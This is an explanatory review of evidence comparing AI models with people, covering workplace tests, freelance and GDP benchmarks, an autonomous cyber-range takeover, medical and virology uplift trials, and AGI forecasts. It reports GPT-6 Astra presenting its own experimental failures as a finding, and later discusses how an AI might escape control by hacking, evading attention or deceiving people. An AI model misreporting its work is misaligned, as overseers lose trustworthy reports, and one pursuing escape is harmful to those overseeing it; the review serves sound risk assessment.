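The models did best when the task was well defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worst when it called for judgment. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their text output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

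In November, Epoch ran the test again with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard, so none could yet be left alone with the work of a small research organisation. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

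There are reasons not to read too much into this. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will always consist of tasks they fail at. Employees also show their drafts to colleagues and then correct the drafts, whereas the models had a single attempt. It would help to know how often a new employee's first draft meets every requirement.

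### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests models on a wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

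When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, which is six projects out of 240. The scores have risen since, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which reports on an update from the summer of 2026:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
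| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.2% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the newer models ran with stronger scaffolding, the software around a model, which may account for some of the gain. But a rise from six projects to about 39 in less than a year is large, regardless of how much came from the models themselves.

The standard is also demanding, because the agent has to match a professional whose work was good enough to serve as the model answer. A second freelancer of equal skill would not match the first on every project, so we could not expect a perfect score from most people who do this work for a living.

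Models look far more capable on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. Professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

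In the autumn of 2025, AI systems matched professionals almost half the time on GDPval and one time in forty on the freelance projects. The freelance projects are long, and many of them produce a building design, a video or audio, so an agent has to look at or listen to its own work to find mistakes. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle much better.

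Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. For example, lawyers spend much of their day working out what the client wants, which the benchmark tasks already specify.

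The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval chooses occupations by their share of the economy, when AI will have its largest effects in a few demanding fields. Its own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. In law and finance, graders normally give no credit for partly correct work, which lowers scores for the same reason as in the example of the 20 requirements. Both models also lost points because safety filters blocked some tasks in biology, security and AI alignment, which reflects a company's decision about what its model may do rather than the model's skill.

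### Hacking and rewriting software

In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was strongly protected and its designers had not planted any way to break in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

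An attacker needs to succeed only once, but these models succeeded every time. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can be reliable over a long and difficult task. However, the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network. AISI has also explained that its simulated networks don't penalise attackers for setting off alerts, so an agent can keep correcting its mistakes until its budget runs out. In a real company, an error might bring a security team, and the attacker might not get another try.

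Rewriting a large program takes even more steps. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the work would once have taken a team a year or two.

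If Claude had got each of Bun's 535,000 lines right 99.99% of the time, and nobody had corrected anything, we would expect more than 50 wrong lines, and the chance of having none would be practically zero. The rewrite succeeded because errors in this kind of work are easy to find. An agent can check the new program by running both it and the old one and comparing the results. Even before the new program runs, the compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, rejects many mistakes.

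An agent that has to invent a new product has no old version to compare it with. Both rewrites also had a human supervisor, so they are better evidence of how much one engineer can now do with agents than of what agents can do on their own. Some programmers rate the agents more highly. The newsletter Latent Space, whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, describes it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". But Kan and colleagues call its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering, although it came first overall on their benchmark.

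### Missing knowledge or missing skill

Even training on every library's contents wouldn't give a model the local knowledge an experienced employee has, such as which customer always pays late, which spreadsheet is out of date and what the director hates in a chart. If this knowledge is what models lack, companies could close much of the gap by writing it down, but more documents won't help if models lack skill.

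The known failures mostly suggest a lack of skill. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style in front of it when it made the crowded chart. GPT-6 Astra could have seen without inside information that its experiment had failed because of a limit it had set itself. Many runs had returned nothing, and a careful researcher would have asked why before writing about the experiment.

A tax case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) illustrates the distinction. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A seller can usually keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told Anna that either date would satisfy this rule. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long delay could be very expensive.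 The agent knew the rule, but a good accountant would also have warned her about the deadline. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the case is easy to check.

The freelance projects lead to the same conclusion. They are self-contained, so the agent has a description of the job and the files that go with it, much as the freelancer did. The freelancer may have been able to ask the client a question or two, but that can hardly explain why Claude Fable 5 fell short on 84% of the projects. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, when the index came out, 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed work, which inside knowledge of the client's business would not have fixed.

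Slay the Spire allows a rough test of how much published knowledge helps. The original game is almost ten years old, and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it, while the sequel came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest difficulty, where the best people win about 95%. It won only 17% in the original, but the original is harder at its top setting. In both games the model was far behind the best players, and training on much more writing about the original didn't close the gap.

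But all these tests supply most of the information the task requires, because otherwise the grading would be unfair. They are therefore bad at detecting missing workplace knowledge. Even Epoch gave its models only what a new employee would get, and new employees become useful partly by spending months picking up things nobody thought to tell them. A better test would also give the same documents to a skilled outsider, whose result would show whether a model failed because of the documents or because of its own limits.

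Models' failures have changed since the days when they miscounted kiwis. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, still found areas where it fell well behind people, but he thinks the gaps no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations and are harder to describe. Most people could not design Epoch's charts or notice Anna's deadline. Failures like these therefore give little support to F1, the premise that models fail at things any person can do, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model without supervision.

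## Whether a model's knowledge makes its users competent

Most people ask a model for advice and do the work themselves, so the result also depends on what they tell it, which parts of the answer they believe, and whether they can carry them out. A model's medical knowledge could exceed any doctor's without making its users better at judging their own symptoms.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, which usually include a search engine, instructional videos and textbooks. Suppose 1% of people can do a task with no help, 10% can do it with the internet, and 12% can do it with the internet and a model. People with both are twelve times as likely to succeed as people with no help, but only 1.2 times as likely as people with the internet alone. The larger figure includes the benefit of the internet, which people would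 have without the model, so the smaller figure measures the model's uplift.

This baseline changes as AI spreads. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, and researchers who want an internet-only group have to block those answers. For many people, the realistic alternative to a new model is an older one. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without any AI would presumably be larger.

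Uplift concerns what people can do while they have the AI. To find out whether they have become more competent themselves, researchers have to test them without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, and then tested them all without it. Students who had used AI scored higher immediately afterwards, and a week later they still had an advantage, though a smaller one. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

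### Medical advice

Altman's remark that ChatGPT diagnoses better than most doctors might suggest that anyone with a phone now has a good doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in Britain, using three models available in 2024, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults to use one of the three models or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant worked through up to two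 scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no member of the public involved:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

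Participants did far worse than the models they were using. In each of the three groups using a model, at most 34.5% of the final responses named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if a third of the responses with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's did. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

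Part of the loss shown in the table occurred in the models' answers, which named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the models had the whole scenario but only about 69% of the time in conversation. This was mainly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor asks about symptoms a patient hasn't thought to mention, and these models evidently didn't ask enough.

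The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. At least half of the participants who had a relevant condition on their screen left it out of their final response. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants kept an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had similar trouble telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

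Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Medical exam questions would not have revealed these problems. The models usually passed on questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

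The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25 regardless of how well they did. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether the people using them would do better too. More medical knowledge could help only a little, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the facts. To help users more, a newer model would have to be better at asking questions and at making clear which of its suggestions matters most.

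Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

### Virology on paper

The same question matters for public safety in biology, because some knowledge that helps people study viruses could also help someone make a weapon. The best-known measure of models' knowledge in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Images accompany 172 of the questions.

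OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, similarly reports that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The test is still more practical than most, because a question about a failed experiment is close to one a researcher might ask a colleague. But after the colleague answers, someone else still has to do the lab work.

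Models help novices a lot with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a study in which people without relevant training had up to 13 hours for biology tasks, with or without access to models. Those with access were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests using only the internet, and the novices with models outscored them on three. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, as in the medical study.

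The multiplier sounds more dramatic than the scores behind it. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with a model, so they were still usually wrong.

AISI's own comparison used a task nearer to laboratory work. Non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor than their odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, 54% of the group with AI models would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

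### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. (This is not the Hong who tested models at Epoch AI.)

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The study then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants spent four hours a day in a real laboratory for eight weeks, up to 156 hours in all.

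The five tasks were chosen to resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and find the right materials. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

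| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models having cut people's chances of success by about three quarters or having more than doubled them.

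There were some signs of a benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without them. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But this was one of many comparisons, and the others showed no clear difference. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even if they rarely helped them finish.

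Because so few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, Active Site gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4.

These results surprised a group of specialists and superforecasters, who had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without to complete the core tasks. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced of the models' usefulness, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Keeping cells healthy depends partly on recognising what healthy cells look like, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

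### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models' advice was often wrong, so the novices' results can't be explained only by a lack of skill in using it.

They looked at the DNA task, where the group with models did slightly worse than the other group. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. This is desk work, and a model that had the relevant information should have been able to do it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had also requested extra pieces, and in their final attempt 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones. Another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 people whose plan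 could have worked, 12 succeeded.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. If all 60 had had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Most of the 29 still failed, so inexperience must have held people back as well as bad advice.

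Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift.

Results on the Virology Capabilities Test had given no sign of the bad advice. Its questions come from experts, who know which details matter and use the right terms. A novice may leave out a crucial detail, as Bean's participants did, and can't tell when the answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may therefore gain more from models than complete beginners. If so, a trial of beginners underestimates how much the models could help a biology graduate.

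### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, written tests overstate the danger because people are limited by their hands-on skill. The evidence fits this fairly well. Models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but the best estimate for laboratory work is a factor of 1.4. A model cannot do the physical work for its user, and philosophers who distinguish knowing how from knowing facts would expect a gap like this between the two results.

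Judgment may also be a limit, and even the newest models have trouble with it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the real records of 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one on their own, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would have lost marks.

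On the other reading, the trial could have missed an effect that matters because it used old models, gave people too little time and had too few participants. The trial's own paper acknowledges that the sample was too small. If access to models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Eight weeks of half-days is also short compared with the time a determined person might spend.

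People who take this view often doubt that inexperience is a major obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They think a novice can learn to handle a pipette in weeks without a teacher, and to follow a written procedure in weeks or months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has described. In their view, the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills. The trial's results partly support this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, so either eight weeks was too short or the basic skills don't enable people to do much.

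Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI has said that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model. Success with a model does not by itself show uplift, since many of Active Site's participants grew cells without one.

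Machines may also take over some of the manual laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed experts on computer tasks that combine biology and programming, and that a laboratory robot assembled DNA using a program written by an OpenAI model. If robots like this become common, a shortage of people with laboratory skills will protect us less. For now, someone still has to get access to the robot, supply it and notice when it goes wrong.

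Repeating the trial with current models could do a lot to settle this. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its method, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of 2026. A new trial should record separately whether each participant had a workable plan and whether they carried it out. If the first reading is right, nearly all participants with models will have good plans but will still fail at the lab work about as often as before, whereas if the second is right, many more of them will finish.

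If 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded again in a repeat of the trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A few dozen in each would be enough to detect a fivefold increase. Another null result from 150 people would therefore be good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

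## How the choice of comparison changes forecasts

The forecasters who overestimated Active Site's results knew the trial would compare novices who had access to models with novices who didn't. But people who forecast when AI will match "humans" often don't specify which humans they mean, so two people can agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart.

### Tasks and occupations

Small differences in a question can have large effects on forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Its 2,778 participants had all recently published in leading AI venues, and different random subsets of them answered different questions.

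One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do all of the work in each occupation without help, better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

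Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (1,714 participants) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (774 participants).

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But since the first of these surveys, in 2016, AI researchers have forecast that it will come later. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 participants in that survey expected high-level machine intelligence in 2061 and full automation in 2138, 122 years after the survey.

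Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, participants had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Participants may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

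The question format also affected the forecasts. Some participants named the year by which they would give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Both the task and the occupation questions compared machines with human workers, so a clear forecast needs to specify both who the workers are and how much of their work the machines have to do.

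### Today's forecasts side by side

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg forecasts when AI will reach "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he distinguishes this from full AGI, which could do everything human minds have done, such as develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. In November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

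Hassabis means something closer to Legg's full AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he now expects it in two to three years. His "Einstein Test" is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked for consistent ability across all cognitive tasks and wondered whether a system that plays Go at championship level could have invented the game.

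The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

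Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults about several milestones, including a Nobel-level discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Forecaster | Human comparison | Breadth required | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Most people | The cognitive tasks they typically do | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | People at their best, including Einstein | The full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
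| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel of superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | A scientist who makes a Nobel-level discovery | One discovery | 91% of them expect it to be possible by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | The same | 39% of them expect it to be possible by 2030 |

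The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than to 50%. The experts were also very uncertain about the timing, giving AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it comes this century.

Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can also be misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises an earlier question about what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" does not think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The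 AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

### What definitions cannot explain

Hassabis and the panel's median expert use different definitions, but they also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Hassabis has about the hardest standard in the table, so if only the definitions differed, his date would be among the latest. Instead, it is some twenty years earlier than the panel's. A system that could rediscover general relativity and do everything else people can do would surely also outperform a very good accountant. The panel's limit on cost might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered before most of the mathematical discoveries of 2026, and some may come from Hassabis running a company that sells AI.

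Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts are closer than they appear in the table. Legg has said that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033, only a few years after Hassabis expects it.

The Anthropic surveys avoid most differences in wording because both groups answered mostly the same questions, and they did so in the same month. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees said when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030.

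The gap of 52 percentage points may not be exact. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Employees couldn't answer "don't know", though they could skip a question. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September, the public's 39% had risen to 44%. These figures are shares of people, so the 91% of employees who expect a discovery don't necessarily think it has a 91% chance. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so some participants may have wondered how much of a discovery the AI has to make by itself.

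The forecasting company FutureSearch compares several well-known forecasters using one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that applying this definition to some of them is "a bit of a stretch". Comparing one person's forecasts over time is safer, because people change their own definitions less often than they disagree with other people's. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who are known for expecting AGI soon, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026.

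### Which people matter for which risk

None of these definitions is right for every purpose. A government that wants to know when a particular danger will arise should ask what a system would have to do to cause it, and who can do that now.

For forecasts of misuse, the relevant comparison is usually a novice with internet access. A model that enables someone without training to make a pathogen is dangerous even if it knows less than the best virologist. There are few virologists, and most have no wish to hurt anyone, so the danger comes from how many other people could gain the same ability. A biology graduate is a useful second comparison, because a graduate may benefit more from the same advice.

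Job loss depends on how AI compares with typical workers and their wages. The panel's definition requires a system to beat the best tenth of a profession. An employer who wants to replace a team of average translators doesn't need that, but does need a system that is cheap enough. Job loss also depends on how much of the work AI can do and how demand responds. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in some occupation, so that one person can now do what five did. Four of the five lose their jobs if customers want no more than before, but none do if lower prices make customers want five times as much. Estimates of how much work AI can do therefore don't show how many people will be out of work. In the surveys by Sacher and colleagues, more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of what they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought this about their own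 jobs.

A single researcher is a poor comparison for AI that speeds up AI research, because laboratories make progress in teams. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone that compares AI with a company's whole engineering staff and doesn't rely on percentiles. Its "Automated Coder", defined in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), is an AI so useful that the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". The company would have a strong incentive to judge this correctly. But the milestone covers only coding, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to choose good research directions even though they could do all the engineering.

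Asking employees whether a model can replace them is less convincing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Forecasting loss of control requires the most demanding comparison. A system trying to escape human control would face companies, armies and governments, which have thousands of specialists, can work around the clock and can switch off its electricity. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, outperforming large groups of experts, is therefore more relevant here than any percentile of individuals.

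### One strong ability

A system can do serious harm long before it meets that standard. In November 1988, a student's program that could do little except copy itself spread across the internet and disabled an estimated tenth of the computers connected to it. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, but its work for Epoch AI was never good enough to use without revision. Anyone who waited for it to match an ordinary employee before worrying about its hacking would have waited too long.

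Uneven ability can also make a system less dangerous. To keep running outside its developer's control, an AI might have to break into computers, pay for electricity and computing power, avoid attention and cope with surprises for months. A model that is brilliant at breaking into computers but bad at avoiding attention would probably get caught.

Gaps in a model's abilities protect us less against misuse than against loss of control, because a human accomplice can fill them. A criminal with common sense but no technical skill would be a good partner for a model with technical skill but no common sense. A model acting alone lacks this help unless it can hire or deceive someone. So a government should assess each dangerous ability separately for misuse, and for loss of control it also has to assess whether the model has enough of them at once.

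### Extrapolating from what we can measure

Many forecasts start from a benchmark and assume that its trend will continue, but knowledge scores would have been a poor basis for them. GPT-4 knew far more than any person, so a forecast based on knowledge alone would have wrongly predicted that it would make discoveries and replace professionals in 2023. The trend in knowledge since then would have led people to expect too little progress. General knowledge scores barely rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and recall of rare facts hardly improved at a given model size. Neither result gave any reason to expect that AI was about to transform mathematics.

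In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers had expected AI to take 27 years to solve problems like these, but it took three.

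Other forecasters were also too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the prize problems by 2040. A proof in 2026 doesn't contradict that forecast, but someone who expected one so soon would have given a much higher probability.

Time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, would have been a better guide, though still too slow. Take the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, which is nearly 11 doublings away:

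log₂(20,000 / 12) ≈ 10.7

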